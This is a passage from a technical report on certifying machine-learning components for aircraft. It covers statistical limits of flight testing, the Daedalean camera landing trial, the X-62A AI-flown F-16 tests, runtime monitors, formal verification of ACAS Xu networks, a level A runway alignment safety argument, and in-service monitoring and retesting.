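A sample of 100 landings could not establish the rate directly. Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 5 metres from its centre, so the centre can be up to 16 metres off the line. If the sideways errors follow a normal distribution, a rate of 10^-6 requires a standard deviation of at most 16/4.89 = 3.27 metres. If the company measured exactly that value over 100 landings, the true value could still be 16 percent higher, which would make the rate about 25 times the limit. With 40 landings, it could be 28 percent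 higher and the rate about 140 times the limit. Very large errors may also be more common in reality than under a normal distribution, so the company needs a simulator that reproduces their causes, such as gusts.

The authorities therefore want some flights near the limits. In its current guidance, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (20 May 2026), the FAA asks companies to aim for the full wind limit used in the simulation. If they make their best effort but the wind is not strong enough, four landings in at least 80 percent of that limit can be enough. EASA makes a similar concession but also checks that the four landings match the simulation and leave a satisfactory margin.

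Both authorities also limit how far a simulator can extend the results to higher airports, where the air is thinner. After about 10 to 15 landings at 5,000 feet above sea level, a company can use simulation to support approval up to 8,000 feet. Landings at 9,000 feet support approval only up to 10,000 feet, and at 11,000 feet the authorities give no credit for simulation. No comparable rule exists for haze or low sun in camera images, but a team could propose one to its authority. For instance, flights in 8 kilometres of visibility might support simulated results down to 6 kilometres, but not 3.

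For guidance that a pilot follows by hand, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. The FAA did not write these numbers for learned systems that advise pilots, but they are a useful reference point for testing such systems.

In guidance from January 1968, the FAA (1968) called service experience in normal operations essential before aircraft used automatic landing in worse weather. Pilots could gain that experience on days when they could see the runway and take over.

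A camera-based system can reuse much of this method, because the aircraft still has to touch down in the same place. The sensor is the hard part, because there is no accepted model of everything a camera might see on approach to a runway. Authorities do publish acceptable models of wind and radio beam errors, so every company can simulate those in much the same way.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. An approach of 90 seconds at six images a second produces 540 images, so 3 million approaches need 1.6 billion. One computer rendering ten images a second would take five years, and 100 computers would take 19 days. A method that needs less computing is to measure the network's errors on real images, build a statistical model of them, and use that model in a fast landing simulator in place of the radio beam's errors. The model has to include how long errors last, because an error that persists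 for ten seconds can push an aircraft off course, while one that changes with every image largely averages out.

### The Florida landing trial

The report on Daedalean's trial is the fullest public account of a learned landing system in flight, although the trial took place more than five years ago. The FAA sponsored the project, but Daedalean's staff wrote the report, which does not represent FAA policy.

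The team mounted a 12-megapixel camera under the right wing of a Cessna 182. One neural network searched each full image for runways, and conventional software tracked them. The system then cropped the chosen runway to a 128-by-128-pixel image, and a second network described its shape with six numbers, such as the angle between its sides. Conventional software combined these with the runway's width to calculate the aircraft's position and tilt, then smoothed the result over time. The second network consisted of four networks with different random starting weights. The system averaged their outputs and used how much they differed as one sign of the result's uncertainty.

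The system's stated limits restricted it to marked, hard-surface runways in daylight, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon and at least 4 kilometres of visibility. It was meant to give guidance between about 3.7 and 0.56 kilometres from the runway, on approach angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees. During the trial it kept giving guidance until touchdown, but the report does not evaluate that last part.

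The two flights included 18 approaches and a final landing each.

| Runway | Training approaches there | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in hard turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two; none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance on all three, despite glare; distance and height slightly low on the first |
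| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began 2.6 kilometres out, then later as the light faded, but always beyond 1.85 kilometres |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | Good guidance by day on an 8-degree approach; no runway found in the evening |

On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. This is much safer than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway, but a fully autonomous aircraft would still have had to abandon the landing.

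Two failures in seven approaches to unfamiliar runways is too little data to estimate a useful failure rate. Even if the approaches are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 71 percent. The approaches were not independent, because both failures had the same cause at the same runway.

The evening results are harder to interpret. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system still gave useful guidance on the last approach to Sebastian, when the runway was barely visible in its images. They also report a complaint from the FAA's pilots that the system did not detect the runway in the evening when the pilots could see it. The pilots may have meant the final landing, or seen the runway earlier than the system did. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. Some of these approaches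 took place after sunset, which is outside the ODD, so they help show how the system fails but should not count towards its success rate within the ODD.

The reference measurements were also too coarse to judge the guidance precisely. On the first approach, the guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track, which the team assumed to be accurate to 10 metres. A 10-metre error changes the vertical angle by 0.12 degrees at the far end of the range but by 0.37 degrees at the near end. The engineers corrected the GPS height using the touchdown point, which removes a constant error but not one that drifts. For automatic landing tests at high airports, the FAA suggests more accurate instruments, such as differential GPS or a laser tracker.

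### Errors on runways missing from the training data

The flights alone cannot show how well the second network handles new runways, but Daedalean also tested it on validation images. The company had more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling the real images took about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in total. The team periodically checked the data for gaps in conditions such as distance, approach angle, sun position, season and terrain, then used the results to plan more flights.

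The table gives the error in one of the six numbers, the position of the near end of the runway in the image. Half of the errors are smaller than the median, and 95 percent are smaller than the figure in the next column. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network predicted, which should be about 68 percent.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Within stated uncertainty |
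|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Random real images from training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Valkaria (Florida) | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on unfamiliar runways was about 11 times as large as on random images from the training approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of its training runways and needed data from more of them. The network got its best result on the synthetic images, so a team that looked only at those would have missed the problem with unfamiliar runways.

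The last column may be more worrying, because only 27 percent of errors on unfamiliar runways were within the stated uncertainty. The stated uncertainty was therefore far too low where the network was least accurate. At Vero Beach, the uncertainty rose enough to stop bad guidance, but these figures suggest that it would not always do so. However, they come from an intermediate stage of training, and the version that flew may have been better.

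Daedalean had designed two checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those the system was built for. One compared the aircraft's position and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness with fixed ranges. The other flagged images for which the network's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The report evaluates these checks separately, but they were unfinished in March 2021 and the team switched them off for the flights, so the trial provides no evidence of how they work in the air. Since the aircraft recorded its images, the team could later run the finished checks on the images of the river, the parallel runways and the dark approaches.

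Daedalean also never collected a final test set for the project, because the system was still in development. Instead, it tested the system on the validation data, which it had already used to choose between models. The errors above are therefore likely to be somewhat lower than they would be on new images of the same kinds.

### Later work on landing by camera

The Florida trial's main weakness was that it covered only five runways at three airports. Acubed's more recent campaign at 100 airports addresses this. Smith explains that a company can introduce self-driving cars one city at a time and collect new data for each, but an airliner's landing system has to work worldwide.

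Acubed flew to collect data, so the size of its campaign shows how varied the images are but not how often a landing system fails. Daedalean's trial shows what went wrong on particular approaches, but it covered too few airports to show how common those problems are. Xwing's runway detector test was also small, with images from nine flights. A certification campaign would need flights as varied as Acubed's, along with the frozen system, reference instruments and approach-by-approach results of a formal test.

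In all of these projects, the learned component finds the runway, and conventional software can then steer. An error in the image therefore affects the aircraft only through a few numbers, such as its distance from the centre line, which engineers can compare with limits and other sensors.

### Learned control in fighter aircraft

The US military has gone further and let trained models fly. Its main test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a modified F-16 fighter. In December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, loaded machine learning programs into it and flew it over several days (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights up to September 2023, when the aircraft first fought mock battles against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other.

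The team trained the agents in simulation, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly them to check how live flight differed from the simulator. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the agents flew defensive manoeuvres first to build up safety. Two human pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, which let the team fly an updated agent within hours without raising new airworthiness questions.

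Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. Over the 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. Such frequent changes are a fast way to improve a system, but they made the final version hard to evaluate because it had flown very little. Even if a single version had flown all 21 flights without failure, that would only have shown that it fails on fewer than about 13 percent of flights.

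*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other gaps in the X-62A's tests, including the lack of real sensors and of uncooperative opponents. The team has since started to close the sensor gap. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (August 2026) reports that the aircraft used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a T-38 jet.

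*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), from another group, describes a filter designed to keep such an aircraft within its limits. The filter uses mathematical rules, not training, to adjust the commands for turning and pulling up before the aircraft reaches a limit. It completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. These results support the filter, but they don't show how good a learned controller's decisions would be inside those limits.

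DARPA and the Air Force have moved from a single research aircraft to several ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers added a kit that connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The announcement shows that the installation works, but it doesn't include the numbers of flights, takeovers and failures needed to judge how reliable the agent is.

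### When a flight counts as evidence for certification

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once. An authority also needs to know how often the system fails, in what conditions, and whether the company will sell the same version that flew. The X-62A dogfights, which Edwards Air Force Base says proved that aircraft can use this kind of AI safely, proved it only for those flights, with two pilots ready to take over. The flights did not produce a failure rate for an agent flying without the pilots.

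The Florida trial was also a demonstration by this standard, although its report is unusually open about failures. The FAA's observers judged whether the guidance was "reasonable", with no numerical limit for passing an approach. The computer was slower than the one planned for the product, the out-of-distribution checks were off, and the software included monitoring that the report does not describe. In a certification test, the company would freeze and record the whole configuration, agree on the limits with the authority beforehand, and report every run.

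The word "autonomous" also causes confusion because it can describe aircraft that do not use machine learning. Wang and colleagues describe an aircraft that can taxi, take off, fly and land by itself, but they do not say that its controller learned any of this from data. Its 200 hours of testing are useful evidence of how crews react to automation, but they cannot support a claim about neural networks. Similarly, the long record of automatic landing by radio beam is evidence that the conventional software can bring an aircraft down to the runway, but not that a new camera can locate the runway for that software.

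### How a campaign can mislead

Testing at familiar airports is one of the easiest ways to get good results. Daedalean flew three data collection flights in the area to prepare for the Florida trial, and 25 of the approaches were to Sebastian's runway 10. Good guidance there shows that the system works on a runway covered by its training data. The table of results separates that runway from Vero Beach, where the network had no training data. Readers could not have seen the difference from a single success rate for all the approaches.

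Weather can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Crews rightly cancel flights in poor visibility, so most completed flights take place on clear days. Each week, the team should compare the weather it has flown in with the weather the ODD covers, while it still has time and money to wait for haze. If a condition is too dangerous to fly in, the team should say that its evidence for that condition comes from simulation.

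Tuning on test flights is harder to spot because fixing faults is part of the team's job. Suppose the team flies four sets of ten approaches, improves the network after each of the first three, and sees three failures, then two, one and none. Only the last ten approaches tested the final version, so despite the encouraging trend, they support a failure rate below 26 percent. Forty approaches without a failure, all flown with one version, would support a rate below 7 percent. The team should therefore save part of its flying budget for testing the system after it is frozen.

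A team that checks enough measures can also find a good or bad result by chance. If it compares flight data with a perfect simulator on 20 independent measures, and counts a difference that would occur by chance 1 time in 100 as a mismatch, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Before the flights, the team should choose the few comparisons that will decide the test's outcome, and use the others to look for things to investigate.

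Leaving out aborted runs can distort the results the most. Suppose a team reports 40 successful approaches but omits five that the pilot broke off because the guidance looked wrong. If all five were failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 7 to 22 percent. Some runs are aborted for reasons unrelated to the system, for example when air traffic control sends the aircraft away. For landings at high airports, the FAA accepts that a landing outside the limits was unrelated to the system only if the data support it, and the company must then repeat the landing successfully. A team testing a learned component can adopt the same rule. It should define the start of a run before the first flight, number every run once it starts, and publish the reason for each one it does not count.

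## Meeting failure-rate targets that testing cannot reach

Forty landings without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 7 percent per landing, and no test programme can run long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A project with a strict target therefore has to combine measured failure rates with an argument about how the whole system works. It can give the learned component a narrower task, check its outputs with independent equipment, prove some of its properties mathematically, and keep measuring failure rates once the aircraft is in service. Each method depends on assumptions that also need evidence.

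### Giving the component a smaller job

The evidence required for a network depends on what the aircraft does with its output. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a network that finds airport signs in camera images, and grade three hypothetical uses of it.

| Use | Who or what can catch a mistake | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | The pilot, who still sees the signs and steers | D |
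| Warns at a "do not enter" sign, then brakes if the pilot does not react | The pilot, who can override it or switch it off | C |
| Guides an aircraft with no pilot during taxiing | Only other equipment | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

Xwing's runway detector also has a limited role. The aircraft has GPS and radio-beam guidance as well, and conventional software checks the network's output before the aircraft uses it. Durand and colleagues therefore rate a missed runway as only a major failure, but they rate the loss of the aircraft's heading as catastrophic.

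Giving an AI component a smaller job shifts part of the risk to the people or systems that catch its mistakes. In the NASA seminar *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) states that if a component is safe only when people behave in a certain way, the team must check that they do. She recommends starting with functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the answer, and a way to step in when it is wrong. Pilots can only partly check the answers on a traffic display. They can look for an aircraft that the display shows, but nothing prompts them to look for one that the network missed.

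### When failures come together

The traffic detector looks at an approaching aircraft many times, so one missed frame does little harm. Suppose the network misses the aircraft in 1 percent of frames, and the system fails only if it misses three frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the probability for any three successive frames is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

But the glare that hides an aircraft in one frame is usually still there in the next. If another miss follows each miss 90 percent of the time, the probability is:

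0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 percent

The average miss rate is the same in both cases, yet the system fails 8,100 times as often in the second. Waiting for more frames barely helps. The chance of an unbroken run of misses takes 89 frames to fall below one in a million, or about a minute and a half at one frame a second, but two light aircraft closing head-on from 3 kilometres meet in about 21 seconds. A higher frame rate would not solve this, because successive frames would be even more alike.

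The team can measure this persistence by counting how often one miss follows another in its recorded encounters. The probability of three misses in a row stays at or below 10^-5 only if no more than about 3 percent of misses are followed by another.

Separate channels can fail together too. Suppose a camera channel has a probability of 10^-5 of failing in a given hour, and a radar channel 10^-4. The probability that both fail is:

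P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(radar fails when the camera has failed)

| How often the radar fails when the camera has failed | Both fail, per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent failures) | 10^-9 |
| 1 in 100 | 10^-7 |
| 1 in 10 | 10^-6 |
| Always | 10^-5 |

The team cannot establish the first row by counting failures in flight. By the rule n = 3/p, they would need 30,000 camera failures during which the radar kept working. At one camera failure every 100,000 hours, that would take 3 billion hours, the same as testing directly for a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

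The team can get closer to the target by recreating conditions in which the camera fails. If it recreates 300 independent cases and the radar works in all of them, it can claim the result in the second row. Any stronger claim has to rest on the design. Engineers look for causes that could disable both channels, such as a shared power supply, clock or processor, or heavy rain. Two networks trained on the same images make a poor pair, because neither has learned from conditions missing from those images.

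Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that redundant channels of different designs might lower a learned component's required assurance level from C to D, but they were still evaluating the idea. Neogi warns that current standards restrict how far a system's architecture can relax the required level. If either of two redundant channels can raise an alert, the system misses fewer aircraft but gives more false alarms. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

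### Runtime monitors and the data they need

A runtime monitor checks the learned component during flight and flags or blocks output that the aircraft should not use. The simplest kind compares measurements such as height or image brightness with fixed limits. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the development data, including ones that no single measurement would reveal. Dmitriev and colleagues propose a version that records the range of each neuron's responses to normal images and flags any image that pushes neurons outside their ranges. They note that it may have to combine many neurons and that engineers would have to choose carefully which layers to monitor.

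Other monitors examine the output. In the design Durand and colleagues describe, a health monitor checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the detected runway is the expected one, whether its four corners form a plausible shape, and whether the estimated position has jumped.

An input can resemble the development data and still produce a wrong answer. The network in Cima and colleagues' example recognises helicopters by a company logo, so it would miss a helicopter without that logo, even if the monitor detected nothing unusual in the image.

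A monitor can also miss wrong answers and block correct ones. Suppose the network is wrong on 1 percent of images, and the monitor blocks 90 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the correct ones. Wrong answers then get through on only 0.1 percent of images, but the monitor blocks answers on 2.9 percent of all images, and more than two-thirds of those answers were correct. Blocking can itself be dangerous. In autonomous flight, losing the traffic detector is hazardous if another aircraft is a threat, even when the system reports the loss, so the aircraft needs something else to rely on when the monitor blocks an answer.

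Evidence for the 90 percent figure can come only from the network's mistakes. To show that the monitor lets through at most 1 percent of wrong answers, the team needs 300 independent wrong answers, and the monitor must block all of them. Improving the network makes the monitor harder to test because mistakes become rarer. A network that errs on 1 percent of images produces 300 mistakes in about 30,000 independent images, while one that errs on 0.01 percent needs about 3 million.

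The team can provoke network errors with dusk, fog or a dirty lens. It should keep some kinds of abnormal image out of the data it uses to set the monitor's threshold, because otherwise the test shows only that the monitor detects the problems it was tuned on. The monitor and the network can also fail together if the monitor relies on the network's uncertainty estimates. In the Florida landing trial, those estimates were far too low on unfamiliar runways, where a warning would have been most useful. A monitor that uses another sensor or a physical limit is less likely to fail in the same conditions as the network.

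### What formal proof can and cannot cover

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, whereas a test checks only one input. Much of the research on verifying neural networks this way has used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that tells uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Its original design looks up each instruction in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls too large for older avionics. Researchers proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks that together take up about 3 megabytes.

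Each network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The system selects a network based on its previous instruction and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same height. The selected network picks one of five instructions: carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove properties of these networks. Each neuron adds up its inputs, then passes on the result if it is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. Fixing which case applies to each neuron turns the network into a set of linear equations, and a standard method can then determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 neurons have 2^300 (about 10^90) possible combinations of cases, too many to check one by one. Reluplex leaves most neurons undecided and splits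 the problem into cases only where it has to.

Katz and colleagues used this method to prove, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report this when that aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

Such proofs concern a single answer. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of answers and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed whole encounters:

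1. They defined a collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.
2. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that a computer could run the networks on every relevant combination.
3. Starting from each collision, they worked out which states one second earlier could have led to it, given the turns the networks would command.
4. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the system is inactive. In the latter case, an encounter that began safely could end in a collision.
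5. They then made the grid finer to check whether the original networks, without rounding, had the same fault.

The original networks allowed collisions even under the assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The rounded version could be proved safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The result shows that a list of true, sensible-looking properties can leave out the one that matters. It does not show that the table-based ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified whole encounters for two simpler systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, so such proofs are possible, but they depend on how well the equations describe the aircraft.

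Network size is the main technical limit on formal verification. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so all known methods can take a very long time in the worst case. In 2023 Durand and colleagues wrote that formal verifiers were slow and limited to small networks of simple design, and in January 2025 Neogi listed scalability as a common weakness of formal methods. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, while a detector for 12-megapixel images can have around 100 million. Bak and Tran's method avoids this limit because it only has to run the network, but its input must be a few numbers, which rules out camera images.

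It is also hard to state what to prove about a network that processes images. A proof cannot establish that the network finds every aircraft without a definition of an aircraft in pixels. Researchers can instead prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image will not alter the network's answer. Durand and colleagues object that most such methods cover sensor noise but not changes in brightness or scale. It is sensible to seek proofs for the part of the system that chooses an avoiding turn from a few numbers, and to rely on measured error rates for the part that finds the aircraft.

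### An argument for a level A runway system

In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a company might argue that a learned component is safe enough for level A. The study describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown, for instance if the pilots are incapacitated. The researchers work for General Electric's successor companies, and their report is not FAA policy.

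The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A filter in front of each network is meant to block unsuitable images. The flight management system, the computer that plans the aircraft's path, combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues rate both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, even when a person can override the system.

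The argument uses the Overarching Properties, three general claims that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards for unconventional software.

| Property | Claim | Evidence that the argument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do | Complete, verifiable requirements; development data that suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples |
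| Correctness | The component meets its requirements in those conditions | A suitable training process; tests of both the trained model and the version on the flight computer, using separate qualification data |
| Innocuity | Anything the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect | A safety assessment that identifies the component's possible failures; a requirement that deals with each one |

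Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can match parts of a neural network to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore count any behaviour that could contribute to a hazard as a failure, including a wrong answer to a normal image that is new to the network. The network cannot detect that mistake, so other equipment has to. In their example, the flight management system must announce a fault when all three results disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

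This check works only if the networks make different mistakes. Paul and colleagues do not require the three networks to differ, and if all three make the same error on a wet runway, they will agree. They also do not say how long a cycle lasts. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres a second and pointing 3 degrees off the centre line drifts 3 metres sideways in 10 cycles if each lasts a tenth of a second. If each lasts a second, it drifts 31 metres, which takes it off a runway 45 metres wide.

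The study's network was enough to work out the argument, but the study does not supply the evidence that a real system would need. The network was trained on 179,327 flight-simulator images of a single runway, each reduced to 128 pixels to keep the network small enough for a verification program. Its squared error was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions.

It also leaves open how to define an unsuitable image, how to assign a probability to a network's failures, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in flight. A level A approval would need answers to all four questions. Paul and colleagues' case for Innocuity depends on proving that an assessment has found every possible failure, which they admit is hard. They also require the training data to include all known variations that can affect the output, but they leave the quality of that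 requirement outside the study, and a reviewer would struggle to say when a data set had failed it. The argument is useful mainly because it lists the claims that need support, so a company and an authority can see which claims are unsupported.

### Can statistics replace understanding?

Engineers and pilots disagree about whether anyone needs to understand how a network reaches its answers. Durand and colleagues consider understanding the network's inner layers useful for finding faults but unnecessary for certification. They think the company should define the ODD and the proportion of each condition in it, then measure how often the final version fails. They also argue that allowing only interpretable models would limit performance and prevent the safety improvements that machine learning offers.

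In their runway detector example, a program chose simulated approaches that would best reveal the boundary between success and failure, then fitted a simple model to estimate the overall failure rate. They deliberately stopped the program after 33 rounds, when the estimate was 5.8 × 10^-3, or 58 times the permitted 10^-4 per approach. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. For simplicity, the example varies only the distance and angle of approach, so the estimate does not cover conditions such as haze or low sun. A real application would need to vary many more conditions and use flight tests to validate the simulator.

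Pilots' organisations, including the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, take the opposite view. Their December 2025 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. It argues that engineers must be able to examine a system after a failure, and that pilots cannot remain responsible for a decision they cannot judge. The two groups want AI to offer options, with the reasons and a level of confidence, and the pilot to choose. ECA adds in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on EASA's proposed rules, that a system at the edge of its ODD may stop answering or invent an answer without telling the user.

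Durand and colleagues compare their approach with hardware qualification, which is based on performance. Neogi explains that the comparison is imperfect because physical parts usually respond smoothly to changes, so a few tests support conclusions about everything in between. Limited tests of a network do not support such conclusions. A random sample can still measure a network's average failure rate, but only for the conditions it covers and only down to the rates that a practical number of tests can establish.

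The network that supports the pilots recognises helicopters by a logo. If most helicopters in the test data carry the logo, the network will score well, and engineers may discover the fault only by examining which parts of the image it responds to. Even after they understand the fault, they still need to measure how often it will matter in flight.

A traffic display can meet some of the pilots' demands. It can show its confidence, leave every decision to the pilot and record what it showed, even though nobody can explain exactly how its weights detect a glider. For an advisory system at level C, those safeguards and a well-measured failure rate seem a reasonable basis for approval. They are not enough for a system that steers without a pilot, because testing cannot come close to confirming the target failure rate and no available explanation of a large network can replace the missing evidence.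 EASA's initial limit on criticality is consistent with this. The agency told Halldale that explanations should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

### Monitoring the system in service

A fleet in service can collect far more hours than any test programme. EASA told Halldale that companies will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. But *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the in-service phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators, so a company has to propose its own plan.

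The usual method is drift monitoring, which compares inputs and outputs in service with those recorded during development. If a new operator flies over snow for half the year, the change will show up in the images without anyone labelling them. A rise in missed aircraft is harder to detect, because a miss produces no output. For aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B, the company can check whether the detector also found them. This check doesn't cover gliders without ADS-B, so the company needs separate test flights for them.

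Even a large change in the miss rate takes time to detect. Suppose the detector normally misses 1 percent of these aircraft, or about 10 in 1,000 encounters. If the company investigates whenever a batch of 1,000 encounters includes at least 19 misses, less than 1 percent of batches will cause a false alarm. But if the miss rate doubles, only about 60 percent of batches will reach that threshold.

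Crew reports need enough detail for engineers to reproduce the event, including the images, the software version, the monitor's status and what the display showed. At one image a second, the traffic detector would produce about 130 gigabytes of uncompressed images an hour. A practical system could keep the last few minutes and save them when the crew reports a problem or a monitor detects one. It should also save random periods, because nobody will report an aircraft that both the crew and the detector missed.

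The company may not be free to train on all the data it records. ECA and IFALPA state that pilots agree to flight data monitoring only for safety monitoring and investigation. They want any use of such data for AI to require pilots' collective consent and include compensation for them. A company that plans to retrain on service data should settle consent and compensation before the first delivery.

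### What to test again after a change

Under EASA's proposal, engineers introduce each retrained version through a documented change process. Neogi lists as an open question whether a change should require full recertification or some continuing form of authorisation. The table is based on which evidence each change affects and is a starting point for discussion with the authority.

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | What to test again |
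|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The ODD, data requirements and unused test data | Error rates in every condition; the match between trained and inference models; the monitor; any formal proofs; replay on the flight computer, then flights |
| New camera, lens or mounting | The model's weights; its running time, if the image size is the same | Calibration, blur, noise and apparent size of aircraft; error rates on images from the new camera; the monitor; flights in the most affected conditions |
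| New airport | The model, flight computer and timing | Whether the airport is inside the ODD; the runway's entry in the database; new approaches there, if the approval covers only named airports |

After retraining, a better average can hide new faults. Suppose the new version finds 12 aircraft that the old one missed, but misses 4 that the old one found. It detects 8 more aircraft overall, but the 4 new misses may all be gliders. The team should examine each new miss before release.

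Changing the camera can affect a network even if the new camera is better, because the network learned from the old camera's noise and colours. The team can mount both cameras on one aircraft and record the same encounters, so that any difference in the results comes from the cameras and their positions.

Test data also becomes less useful with repeated updates, so the team needs fresh data. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team withhold part of each new data collection from the developers. The developers would learn the general kind of failure, such as distant runways on steep approaches, but would never see the images.
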